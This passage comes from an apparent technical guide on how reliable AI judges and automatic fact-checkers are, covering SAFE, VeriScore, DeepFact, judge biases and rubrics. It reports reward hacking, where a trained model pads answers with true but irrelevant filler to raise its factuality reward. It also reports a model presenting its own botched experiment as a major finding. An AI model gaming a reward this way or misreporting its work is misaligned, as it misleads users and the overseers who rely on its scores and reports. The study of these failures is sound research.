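Human checking cost $4 per biography, so the team also built automatic versions. For each of the three systems tested, the best version came within two points of the human score, but no version was best for all three. ChatGPT with Wikipedia passages was 0.8 points off for Perplexity AI and 6.8 points too high for ChatGPT's own biographies. A smaller open model, combined with a check on how probable each word was, came within 1.4 points for InstructGPT and ChatGPT but was 9.9 points too low for Perplexity AI. ChatGPT judged individual facts more accurately, but its mistakes added up because it mostly erred by accepting facts it should have rejected, while the smaller model's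 mistakes partly cancelled out.

SAFE (2024) extended the method beyond biographies by searching Google instead of Wikipedia. It also added steps to rewrite vague claims and remove irrelevant ones, and introduced the F1@K metric.

*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared SAFE with human labels on seven collections of text. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, SAFE's balanced accuracy ranged from 51.6% to 58.7%, barely better than guessing. The test put SAFE at a disadvantage because a sentence failed if any claim taken from it failed, and SAFE extracted about 94 claims from a typical answer of 31 sentences. SAFE's successor, VeriScore, scored between 60.3% and 70.3% with the same judge but left more sentences without a verdict.

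*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), a successor to SAFE, is designed to extract only claims that evidence could settle. SAFE had produced claims such as "3.2 is a number", and its relevance step sometimes threw out claims worth checking. VeriScore uses the neighbouring sentences when extracting a claim, so it doesn't need a separate rewriting step.

Three raters preferred VeriScore's lists of claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 judgements. But the team had asked them to choose the list with the least unverifiable content, and had left out SAFE's relevance step, which might have removed some of that content. For the verdicts, three people judged 50 claims using the same search results, and all three agreed on 82% of the claims, a kappa of 0.73. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore, run with GPT-5, as its main measure of factuality.

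### Five training methods, one score

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) used VeriScore to compare five published methods for training models to make fewer false statements. They first rebuilt each method in its original setting, but could not fully reproduce the published results of any of them. They then applied all five to the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested the resulting models on two sets of short questions and two sets of prompts that call for long answers: 495 requests for biographies and 253 other factual requests, called Alpaca-Fact.

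The table shows the results for biographies. The last two columns give no credit for supported claims that are irrelevant to the request.

| Training method | Claims per answer | Precision | Precision, relevant claims only | F1@20, relevant claims only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 0.351 | 0.283 | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 0.338 | 0.294 | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 0.343 | 0.284 | 0.326 |
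| KnowRL | 29.8 | 0.281 | 0.237 | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 0.342 | 0.301 | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.374 | 0.372 | 0.036 |

No method improved results substantially. FAITH had the highest precision because it had learned to answer in a few words, and its biographies averaged less than one claim. FactGRPO's gain of 0.017 in the last column was statistically significant at K = 20 but not at K = 23.

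The study gives stronger evidence about the score than about the training methods. Amatya and colleagues trained each method only once, on one fairly small model, and gave FactGRPO about a tenth of its published training steps, so longer training might have worked better. But they scored the same answers in several ways, which shows directly how much the result depends on the scoring.

### Errors from splitting the text

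When Amatya and colleagues scored the same answers twice, fewer than half of the answers produced identical lists of claims both times. The lists could still be accurate. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), a manual check of 410 extracted claims found only one that misrepresented the original answer and 13 that didn't make sense on their own.

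Two accurate lists of claims from the same biography can still give different scores. If one run keeps "born in Leeds in 1931" as a single claim, the wrong year makes the whole claim false, and Calloway's biography gets no credit for the correct birthplace. Precision is then 3/5, or 0.60, instead of 0.67.

Some statements lose part of their meaning when a model splits them. Song and colleagues give the example of a claim that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship solidified his reputation as a martial artist. A judge could confirm both the victory and the reputation without confirming that the victory strengthened the reputation. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) proposes that splitting helps only if each part has its own matching evidence and gets a reliable verdict, and can otherwise make the check worse.

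The filter for unverifiable content also lets some odd items through. Amatya and colleagues found bare song titles and several near-identical statements that one person was an activist or a community leader among the supported claims, and each of these items added to the score.

### Errors from searching

A true claim gets the same mark as a false one if the search finds nothing to support it. Calloway's work on the mosses of Shetland is an example, and such cases may be common. When people labelled 320 claims for VeriScore, they found 144 unsupported, but the evidence contradicted only nine of those and left the other 135 unresolved. A precision of 55% therefore doesn't mean that 45% of the claims are false.

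The choice of source also affects the models' scores and ranking. Amatya and colleagues rechecked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results. The untrained model's precision fell from 0.351 to 0.140, because Wikipedia supported only about two fifths of the claims that the web had supported. FLAME and FactGRPO moved from just below the untrained model to above it.

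Giving the judge more search results isn't a reliable fix. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini check whole sentences with different amounts of evidence.

| Evidence | Accuracy | Unsupported sentences caught |
|---|---|---|
| Ten snippets | 79.3% | 16.1% |
| Twenty snippets | 80.3% | 10.9% |
| Passages from five full pages | 77.0% | 8.9% |
| Ten snippets, then a second search for unresolved parts | 81.7% | 52.0% |

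Accuracy is high in the first three rows mainly because most sentences were supported and the judge accepted nearly everything. Extra material made it accept even more sentences, perhaps because irrelevant text interfered with its checks. A second search aimed at the unresolved parts of a sentence helped far more.

Checking facts is harder still in specialist subjects. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, tested GPT-5.4 on answers about mental health and pregnancy in which clinicians had marked the errors. Even with passages that a strong search model retrieved from a collection of 30.3 million medical texts, GPT-5.4 refuted only 25.6% of the erroneous claims. Treating every claim without clear support as an error raised the share caught to 55.8%, but more than half of the flags were then false alarms.

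The main problem seems to have been the evidence. Only 14.5% of the passages met all the study's criteria, such as covering the right group of patients and directly confirming or denying the claim. GPT-5.4's reasoning about the passages was sound in 89% of cases. It didn't find more errors when allowed to reason for longer, and it found fewer when Google results replaced the medical collection.

### Errors from judging and combining

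To check VeriScore's verdicts, two members of Amatya's team independently labelled 300 claims, 50 from each of the six models. The sample was split evenly between claims that VeriScore had marked supported and unsupported, and between those it had marked relevant and irrelevant. Both annotators thought that 24 of the 300 weren't claims. They agreed 78% of the time on whether the search results supported a claim, a kappa of 0.50.

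VeriScore matched the annotators' verdict on 84% of the 203 claims where they agreed with each other. It was much more reliable when it accepted a claim (the annotators confirmed 97% of these verdicts) than when it rejected one (65%).

The annotators also judged only from the search results, so these wrong rejections are in addition to any failed searches. VeriScore accepted an average of 12.0 of the 27.6 claims in the untrained model's biographies. If the audit's rates applied to all of these claims, the evidence would support about 17. This estimate is rough because it ignores disputed claims and the sample contained disproportionately many irrelevant ones.

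VeriScore was too strict in this audit, but GPT-4o-mini was too lenient in Wang and colleagues' test, so a developer can't assume that open fact checks all err in the same direction. *EAVer* (2026) treats wrong acceptances as the more serious error and reports them separately.

Even when the verdict on every claim stays the same, a precision score can change depending on how answers without checkable claims are counted. FAITH gave such answers to most Alpaca-Fact prompts. Its precision is 0.101 if they count as zero and 0.781 if they are left out, which implies that only about 13% of its answers contained a claim. Because the higher figure covers only that 13%, a precision score should be reported with the share of answers that contain no claims.

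The choice of K can also change the score. K depends on which models are being compared, so adding one that writes longer answers can lower every model's recall. Amatya and colleagues tried values of K from 5 to 29 on the same biographies, and the untrained model's F1@K fell from 0.442 to 0.331, but the order of the methods stayed the same.

### True claims that don't answer the question

The sentence about mosses in Calloway's biography is true but gives no information about her. Amatya and colleagues call such statements filler claims. If the mosses sentence counts as a claim but gets no credit, precision falls from 0.67 to 0.50 and F1@8 from 0.57 to 0.43.

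Each method that gave long answers produced filler in 178 to 223 of its 490 biographies. Withholding credit for irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on Alpaca-Fact. The real effect is probably smaller, because the model that labelled relevance was often too strict. In the audit, people agreed with 99% of its "relevant" labels but only 55% of its "irrelevant" ones.

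Filler can earn a high reward during training. The main part of FactGRPO's reward is S / (1 + T), the number of supported claims divided by one plus the total number of claims. If a model has no information about a person, a response that only states this gets zero. A response that adds 13 true statements about something else gets 13/14, or 0.93.

One FactGRPO model did almost exactly this when asked about a garden designer called Diego Suarez. It wrote that it had no information about him, described what garden designers do, named three famous ones and apologised. This answer scored 0.93 on the factuality part of the reward. Asked about a humorist called Shaolin, the model wrote about the Shaolin Temple and scored 0.84. These examples come from a run without the reward's relevance term, but restoring that term made little difference because it adds at most 0.1.

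Amatya and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means raising the reward without improving what it was meant to measure. Filler clearly raises the reward, but it's less clear that training made the model write more of it. About 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained filler, at the bottom of the range for methods that produce long answers. Longer training might have had a larger effect. A later section covers rewards designed to counter filler.

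FActScore's human checkers could label a fact irrelevant, and it then earned no credit. The automatic versions check only whether a fact is true.

### Research reports and disputed expert labels

A snippet may be enough to confirm a date of birth, but it is much less useful for checking a research report, where a claim may depend on details from several papers. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested fact checkers on reports written by research agents, models that search and read many sources before writing.

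The team first needed reliable gold labels, and experts alone couldn't provide them. PhD-level specialists checked reports on questions they had posed in their own fields. Some of the claims had known answers, but the specialists couldn't tell which. They labelled 60.8% of those claims correctly. About four in five of them contained an error the team had inserted, so labelling them all unsupported would have scored about 80%. The result mainly shows how easily experts overlook such errors, and may not reflect their accuracy on ordinary claims.

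The team then required any model that disagreed with the current label to submit evidence, and an expert decided which side had the better case. After three rounds with increasingly strong models, accuracy on the known-answer claims reached 90.9%. The experts didn't simply defer to the models. On these claims, a correct model led a mistaken expert to the right answer in 22.4% of cases, while a mistaken model misled a correct expert in only 2.8%.

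Experts did better here when they reviewed a model's evidence than when they worked alone, which complicates the rule of thumb that hard checks should go to people.

The table compares several checkers on the revised labels, all using GPT-4.1. Huang and colleagues treat the cost of the snippet-based checkers as negligible.

| Checker | Accuracy | Supported claims accepted | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
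| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37.0% | Negligible |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | Negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88.2% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 89.0% | $0.21 |

About 59% of the claims were supported, so a judge that accepted every claim would have beaten both VeriScore and SAFE. Both systems rejected most of the supported claims, often because no single snippet contained the necessary information. GPT-Researcher, a general research agent, often accepted a claim only because a source discussed the same topic.

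DeepFact-Eval, the team's own checker, reads the whole report to understand a claim and then runs several searches. It summarises the documents it finds, looks in each one for answers to detailed follow-up questions, and searches again if it still lacks enough evidence. The test may favour it somewhat, because two versions of DeepFact-Eval helped revise the labels. But it also matched 84.6% and 82.0% of the existing labels on two older datasets.

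Its main drawback is the price. Checking a report with 300 claims would cost about $350 one claim at a time, or $63 in groups of ten. This may be acceptable for a report that someone will rely on, but not for scoring thousands of answers during training.

### Giving more weight to important facts

None of these checks detects when an answer leaves out something essential. Min and colleagues give the example of an accurate biography of Mary I of England that never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. F1@K would penalise this biography only if it had too few facts overall.

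*Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) measures recall against a list of facts that the answer should contain. The system searches for documents about the request, extracts facts from them and removes duplicates. A judge then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance (how directly it helps answer the request) and for salience (how central it is to the topic). The system rescales both ratings linearly to run from 0 to 1 and adds them to get the fact's weight.

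For Calloway, the list might look like this:

| Fact from the documents | Relevance | Salience | Weight | In the biography? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She was a botanist | 5 | 5 | 2.00 | Yes |
| She won the Harcourt Medal in 1974 | 5 | 4 | 1.75 | Yes |
| She founded a plant collection in Shetland | 5 | 4 | 1.75 | No |
| She was born in 1933 | 4 | 3 | 1.25 | No |
| Her brother kept bees | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | No |

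The biography covers two of the five facts, so its ordinary recall is 0.40. Its weighted recall is higher, at 3.75/7.00, or 0.54, because it includes some of the most important facts. Filler doesn't raise either score, since facts about mosses in general wouldn't be on the list.

Jafari and colleagues tested six models and concluded that they are generally better at precision than at recall. This held for all six on biographies, but on LongFact, a set of prompts covering 38 topics, three had higher recall than precision, including GPT-4o-mini (42.6% recall and 38.6% precision).

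The low scores on biographies also suggest that the evidence was sparse. GPT-4o-mini's precision on them was only 13.3%, while human checkers in 2023 had given the older ChatGPT 58.3% on biographies from the same benchmark. The newer model is unlikely to be that much worse. The documents yielded only 11.4 facts per person on average, so many true claims probably had no matching fact.

Weighted recall therefore has the same weakness as precision. If the search misses a document, its facts are missing from the list and the answer gets no credit for including them. The weights also come from a judge whose ratings the paper doesn't compare with human ones. Even so, weighted recall comes closer to what a reader wants from a biography than a fixed K does.

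### Comparing systems and labelling single claims

The case for open fact checking is strongest when comparing systems. Min and colleagues used their automatic versions to score 6,500 biographies, which would have cost $26,000 to check by hand. Scores from the two best versions had a correlation of 0.99 across 12 models and a set of human-written biographies, even though the versions made different errors on individual facts.

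Errors that affect two systems equally also tend to cancel out in a direct comparison. When Amatya and colleagues used SAFE to score one model twice on 64 prompts, the results differed by 1.5 points. When they scored the published FactAlign model and its untrained version together on 190 prompts, they found a gain of 2.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 4.2). The gain was similar, at 3.1 points, when they used Wikipedia instead of web search.

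Comparisons across papers are much less reliable. FactAlign's published code tests models on a newer version of the LongFact prompts, and that change shifted the scores of identical models by about 19 points. Scoring errors also don't cancel out when two systems write very differently, as FAITH's short answers show. Developers should score the systems together, with the same prompts, sources, judge and K, and report the number of claims and refusals with the scores.

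The method can also be expensive. In 2024, Song and colleagues spent $1,038 to score 400 answers with commercial models, or about $2.60 each. They then trained small open models to do the same work, which removed most of the cost, but extracting the claims still took about four hours on one graphics processor. In Wang and colleagues' tests, VeriScore needed an average of 45 model calls and 34 searches per answer, and SAFE needed 125 calls and 94 searches. A training run would repeat this process for every answer it scores.

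Single verdicts need more caution than averages, especially if they will be used as training labels. People confirmed 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections, so it makes sense to check rejected claims with a second search or a stronger judge before penalising a model for them. On research reports, only 71.9% of VeriScore's acceptances were right, so acceptances there need checking too.

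## Tasks on which AI labels are unreliable

Some checks stay unreliable even when the prompt contains all the evidence. People may disagree about the answer, so the judge has no clear target. There may be a right answer that is too hard for the judge to find. Or the judge's label may depend on something irrelevant, such as which of two answers came first. All three problems lower a judge's agreement with people, but they need different remedies. For example, switching to a stronger judge can help with harder problems but can't resolve differences in taste.

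### When people disagree

Tone, persona and taste are the usual examples of questions without an agreed answer. In *IF-RewardBench*, the gap between AI judges and people was widest on style and situation, but this doesn't show that people disagree with each other.

In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested 11 models as judges on JUDGE-BENCH, their collection of 20 datasets with human labels. It contains more than 70,000 items and covers properties ranging from grammar to toxicity. The models received the human raters' original instructions where these were available. The team compared the models' labels with the human ones using Cohen's kappa for categories and, for graded scores, the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1. Where several people had labelled the same items, the team also estimated how well one person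 matches the group's combined verdict.

| Task | Measure | GPT-4o | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual consistency of summaries (QAGS) | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Quality of recipes | Spearman | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Quality of news summaries (NewsRoom) | Spearman | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Replies in a conversation (Persona Chat) | Kappa | 0.24 | 0.88 |
| Replies in a conversation (Topical Chat) | Kappa | 0.05 | 0.58 |
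| Safety of chatbot conversations (DICES) | Kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |

In the first three rows, GPT-4o matched the group about as well as one person did, or better. DICES is the clearest case of human disagreement, since one person's kappa with the group was only 0.27. But that disagreement doesn't explain why GPT-4o scored below zero, which means it agreed with people less often than expected by chance. Bavaresco and colleagues partly blame safety training, which makes models refuse such questions or give an explanation instead of a label. However, they replaced unusable replies with random labels, which should pull kappa towards zero rather than below it. The six models with the most usable replies all scored below zero on this dataset, so their labels may reflect a different standard of safety from the raters'.

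GPT-4o did badly as a judge on Persona Chat even though people mostly agreed with each other, so its failure doesn't show that the task is subjective. The models tested are from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

On graded tasks, all the models agreed more with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues speculate that non-experts and models may both rely on surface features, while experts apply stricter criteria. The models also agreed with people more about human-written text than about machine-written text. This is a problem for AI feedback, which scores machine-written answers, although the two kinds of text came from different datasets and may differ in other ways.

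### Stable averages from people who disagree

A group's average score can be stable even when its members disagree. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six judges score the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when raters give the same item the same score and falls when differences between raters are large compared with differences between items.

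The paper gives the reliability of each group's average score. An average of 12 raters is naturally steadier than an average of six, so a fair comparison needs the reliability of a single rater. If R is the reliability of an average of k raters, a single rater's is

R / (k − (k − 1)R)

The table applies this formula to the results on a scale from 0 to 5.

| Task | 12 people | Six judges | One person | One judge | People's average against judges' average |
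|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.978 | 0.969 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.905 |
| Toxic language | 0.953 | 0.963 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.862 |
| Moral choices | 0.949 | 0.957 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.891 |
| Truthfulness | 0.881 | 0.820 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.565 |
| Open-ended answers | 0.899 | 0.632 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.517 |
| Summaries | 0.930 | 0.573 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.582 |

People disagreed a good deal about summaries and open-ended answers, but the average judgment of 12 people was stable, so there was a shared opinion for the AI judges to match. The AI judges mostly failed to match it, and they agreed with each other less than people did.

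The judges' average scores on these tasks were fairly close to people's, differing by about 10% of the scale for both summaries and sentence similarity, and by 8.5% for open-ended answers. But while sentence pairs range from identical to unrelated, summaries are often similar in quality, so a 10% error is enough to change their order, which a preference label records.

The choice of scale also affects the scores. For sentence similarity, judges roughly doubled their scores when the scale went from 0–5 to 0–10, so little was lost. For open-ended answers, the average agreement between the same judge's scores on the three scales was only 0.74, and for the smallest judge, Mistral 7B, it was 0.48.

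Across all tasks, judges agreed best with people on the 0–5 scale (0.853), followed by 0–100 (0.840) and 0–10 (0.805). For open-ended answers, however, 0–10 did best. With 25 items per task, some of these differences may be due to chance, and the judges weren't allowed to reason at length. The evidence supports keeping to one scale more strongly than it supports any particular scale. Still, a developer who uses ratings out of ten as a direct reward, as Lee and colleagues did in their 2023 experiments, might try 0–5 as well.

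On matters of taste, one person's label is weak evidence, and an AI judge's label may be weaker. Having several people label the same items shows whether they agree. If they don't, the developer has to decide whose taste the model should serve.

### When the judge can't work out the answer

*JudgeBench*, by Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), tests whether AI judges can pick the correct one of two answers to a difficult question in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or coding. The same model wrote both answers in a pair, so they are similar in style and the judge has to find the mistake. GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, was right about three quarters of the time.

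Those scores are two years old and are a poor guide to current judges, which can solve much harder problems. But the pattern in them still suggests that a judge has trouble marking work it couldn't do itself.

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on a more practical task, checking how a model uses software tools. Suppose a customer asks for a text message saying where a parcel is. The model should look up the order, check the depot and send the message. A program compares the model's calls with a correct sequence and gives four scores from 0 to 1, for choosing the right tools, filling in the right fields, calling the tools in the right order and covering the whole request. Judges score the same four things as 0, 0.5 or 1.

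The benchmark mainly measures how close the judge's scores are to the program's, not the share of verdicts that were right. If the model doesn't check the depot but fills in every field correctly, the program's scores are 0.67, 1, 0.33 and 0.67. A judge that gives full marks for everything is off by 0.33 on average, which counts as 67% agreement. The best possible judge would get only 87.5%, because it can't give a score of 0.67.

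The paper reports that all six judges levelled off at 77–82% on hard requests when they could not see the correct sequence of tool calls. Its full results vary more widely, and they depend more on which model made the tool calls than on which judge scored them.

| Model making the calls | Lowest judge | Highest judge | Average | Average with a revised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 69.0% | 73.3% | 70.6% | 76.2% |
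| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.9% | 79.0% | 77.2% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.1% | 81.7% | 81.4% | 82.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.3% | 84.6% | 84.3% | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.4% | 81.2% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

Surprisingly little separated the judges, which ranged from an open model with 20 billion parameters to GPT-5.4. The prompt's instruction to start from full marks may be part of the reason, because a judge that always gives full marks gets an agreement score equal to the average mark of the model it is judging. When the prompt had judges start from 0.5 instead (last column), agreement rose by four to six points for the two weakest models but by a point or less for the others, so the prompt doesn't explain the plateau for those others.

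Verma and colleagues made requests harder by wording them more vaguely while keeping the same correct sequence. A vague request may have several reasonable solutions, so some of the judges' errors could be legitimate differences of opinion. But when a person checked 120 of the hard cases, the program's scores matched the person's 92.7% of the time, so most of the program's verdicts seem fair.

Common ways of improving a judge didn't help much on this task. The average of all six judges scored 79.5% on GPT-5.4's hard cases, about the same as a good single judge. Switching one judge's reasoning mode on or off changed its score by at most 0.3 points, although reasoning had clearly helped judges with format constraints in the earlier tests. Showing judges the correct sequence had mixed effects. It lowered the average agreement of Gemini 2.5 Pro by 3.9 points and of GPT-5.4 by 1.5, apparently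 because they became too strict about the order of the calls.

### Work that is hard to inspect

Sometimes an AI judge has all the files but can't use them properly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to replace the human evaluators of the Remote Labor Index, a test of real freelance projects such as floor plans, animations and 3D models. The evaluators decide whether a paying client would accept each piece of work. The automated judge was an advanced agent that opened the files in the relevant software. Its developers set its threshold so that it accepted about 3% of the work by four earlier models, close to the human rate of 3.3%.

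| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

At most 35% of the AI judge's acceptances for GPT-5.5 were right, even assuming the judge accepted every project that people accepted. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to model a bathroom in 3D and produce a realistic picture of it. The 3D model was crude and malformed, and the attractive picture came from an image generator. A judge has to open the 3D file and look around to notice this, and current agents are poor at operating that kind of software.

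The judge ranked the models almost correctly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90. A developer could use it to tell which of two models is better, but its acceptances would make poor training labels because they would reward a model for producing an attractive picture instead of doing the work.

This example also shows why testing a judge on older models isn't enough. The judge's threshold worked for the models used to set it but failed on newer models whose work looked better than it was.

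Sending the hardest cases to people isn't always the best solution, since human labels in *Hybrid Preferences* helped most on prompts of moderate difficulty. When a program can run or measure the work, using it is usually a better use of money than getting another opinion.

### When the judge responds to something irrelevant

Order bias, the tendency to prefer an answer because of its position in the prompt, was far stronger in the smallest PaLM 2 judge than in the largest. Averaging over both orders removes much of it but requires running the judge twice for each comparison.

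Newer judges can be inconsistent too. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Feng and colleagues in which leading judges failed to keep consistent preferences in about a quarter of difficult cases. The study repeated comparisons and also checked for circular preferences, where a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The figure therefore reflects more than order bias, and swapping the order of the answers won't fix circular preferences.

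Length bias is a preference for longer answers beyond any benefit to the reader. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois and colleagues (2024) asked a model to be either brief or detailed, and had a judge compare these answers with the model's normal ones. The brief answers won about 23% of the time and the detailed ones 64%. Some of the detail may have been useful, so the difference may not all be bias. A statistical correction for length narrowed the range to roughly 42–52%. Models also learn easily to write longer answers.

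Judges can also respond to style when they should be checking substance. In LLMBar, one of the datasets in JUDGE-BENCH, the judge picks which of two answers follows an instruction. In its adversarial part, the wrong answer is superficially appealing, for example because it has a more engaging tone. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.84 on the ordinary part and 0.58 on the adversarial part. For Mixtral-8x7B, a smaller open model, kappa fell from 0.54 to 0.06, which is close to chance.

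### Judges that prefer their own answers

Self-preference means a judge rates its own answers higher than they deserve. It is hard to measure because a good model's answers may deserve high scores.

The simplest test for self-preference compares a judge's average score for its own answers with its average score for other models' answers. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Kimi K2.6 scored its own answers 1.09 points higher and GPT-5.5 scored its own 0.86 higher, but Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 lower and a small Qwen model scored its own 0.90 lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the study controlled for other differences.

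A judge that prefers its own wrong answer to a correct one may be favouring itself, or it may be unable to identify the correct one. To separate these explanations, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge chooses that answer over the correct one just as often, its preference didn't depend on having written the answer.

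The study tried this with 16 models and nine datasets, and reran the experiments of four well-known papers on self-preference. On average, 89.6% of the measured effect came from the judges' uncertainty. Half of the experiments that had reported self-preference no longer showed a statistically significant effect. Much of what researchers had called self-preference therefore came from judges that couldn't work out the answer, the problem described in the previous section.

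Judges probably still have some bias towards their own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares how a judge ranks its own answer with how outside judges rank it. If a judge puts its answer third and the others put it fourth on average, the judge has favoured itself by one place, even though the answer didn't win. On medical questions, every judge favoured its own answers in this way, and the effect persisted after the study controlled for answer order and generous scoring in general.

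Hiding which model wrote each answer would have done little to reduce the judges' self-preference. It was about 8% smaller when the judges had that information. Judges also favoured answers from other models in their own family about as much as their own. One explanation is that related models apply similar standards, so a judge gives high scores to answers that make the choices it would have made, even if it doesn't recognise the author.

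More capable judges may not be fairer. Yang, Hu and colleagues studied 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026). According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), they found that greater capability doesn't reduce self-preference and can make it worse.

The same problem could arise when a judge compares its own work with a person's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees. If such a model preferred its own output to better human work, that wouldn't prove self-preference in the strict sense, because the model might be unable to see why the human work was better. Either way, training on such preferences would move a model away from the better work.

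A model can overlook a flaw in its own work. In an earlier round of the tests in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to finish, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then presented these failures as a major finding about what the models could do. If it missed the mistake while writing up the experiment, it might well miss it as a judge.

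Given the results on model families, a judge from a different family is a sensible choice for training, but it won't help with mistakes that all the judges share.

### Breaking a vague question into narrow ones

Many developers would reply that they don't need to ask a judge such vague questions, because they can use a rubric instead.

*Rubrics as Rewards*, by Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), applies this idea to training. For each prompt, a strong model reads a reference answer and writes a rubric of roughly 7 to 20 criteria, marking each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. A judge then uses the rubric to score answers from the model being trained. On medical questions, the best version of this method scored up to about 30% higher, in relative terms, than training with a single overall rating from the judge.

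The test behind that result was HealthBench (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which also uses a rubric and a judge. It can show that training on rubrics makes a model better at satisfying rubrics written by doctors, but not whether the model has lost some quality that neither set of rubrics mentions.

HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations about health. A group of 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for them, and GPT-4.1 decides whether an answer meets each one. OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with physicians' on 34 criteria that physicians had agreed were especially important, and GPT-4.1 had a macro-F1 of about 0.71. On five of the seven themes, it agreed with physicians more closely than the average physician did.

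This is good evidence that the judge can stand in for one physician on those criteria, but much weaker evidence that its verdicts are right. A macro-F1 of 0.71 is well short of 1, and the physicians' results show that they often disagreed with each other too, even about narrow questions. The check also covered only the shared criteria. Most of the others each belong to a single conversation, and nobody tested the judge on them in the same way.

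Splitting a judgement into parts works better when each part has a factual answer. OpenAI's *PaperBench* tests models on reproducing research papers and grades their attempts with detailed rubrics. One criterion is whether the code uses Euclidean distance to find the centre of a group of points. The best AI judge had an F1 of 0.83 against expert verdicts. That score isn't directly comparable with HealthBench's macro-F1, but it is respectable for work that would take an expert a long time to check.

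Asking narrow questions helps less when the judge can't answer them either. In Verma and colleagues' experiments with tool calls, giving separate instructions for each of the four scores raised one judge's agreement by 4.8 to 6.5 points, compared with a looser prompt. With another judge and another model, agreement rose by 3.9 points on easy requests and 2.4 on medium ones, but fell by 0.8 points on hard ones.

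A rubric doesn't reliably remove bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, self-preference was no weaker without the rubric, so the judges weren't just rewarding answers that fit its criteria. The paper also cites earlier work by Pombal and colleagues in which self-preference persisted even with completely objective rubrics.

### What a rubric leaves out

The best man's speech from an earlier section shows what goes missing. A developer might replace "Will this amuse the guests?" with three questions that are easy to check:

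| Criterion | Speech A | Speech B |
|---|---|---|
| Lasts under five minutes | Yes | No |
| Tells a story about the groom | Yes | Yes |
| Mentions the bride | Yes | No |
| Would make the guests laugh | No | Yes |

With only the first three criteria, speech A gets full marks and speech B gets a third of the marks, but anyone who heard both would prefer B. The developer can add the fourth criterion, but doing so raises the original question again, with the same disagreement among people and the same doubts about the judge.

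The missing criterion is obvious in this case, but people often notice what they wanted only when they see an answer that lacks it. A doctor may realise that a reply is frightening, or a manager may realise that a review is accurate but cruel. If the rubric doesn't mention the problem, the judge has no reason to take off points for it. When people compare whole answers instead, they can react to things nobody thought of beforehand.

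Choosing the weights is another problem. If all four criteria count equally, speech A wins by 0.75 to 0.50. Speech B wins if laughter counts more than twice as much as each other criterion, and at four times as much it wins by 0.71 to 0.43. The developer can't determine the right weight by checking the individual criteria more carefully.

*Rubrics as Rewards* tested two ways to score an answer against a list of criteria. In one, a program added up the verdicts on each criterion using fixed weights. In the other, the judge saw all the criteria and chose an overall score. The second generally worked better, perhaps because the importance of a criterion depends on the rest of the answer, but it relies again on an overall judgement that nobody can check item by item.

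A high total can also hide an important failure. In the October tests at Epoch AI, the two best models met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong and colleagues note that some of these were easier, such as suggesting promising research directions, while the models struggled to turn those directions into workable experiments. If an employee had submitted the work, Hong and colleagues would have rejected it or sent it back on every task. As a reward, 0.65 would have counted as fairly good. A developer can avoid some of this by giving a score of zero to any work that fails an essential criterion, but someone who knows the work still has to decide which criteria are essential.

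## Testing a judge before relying on its labels

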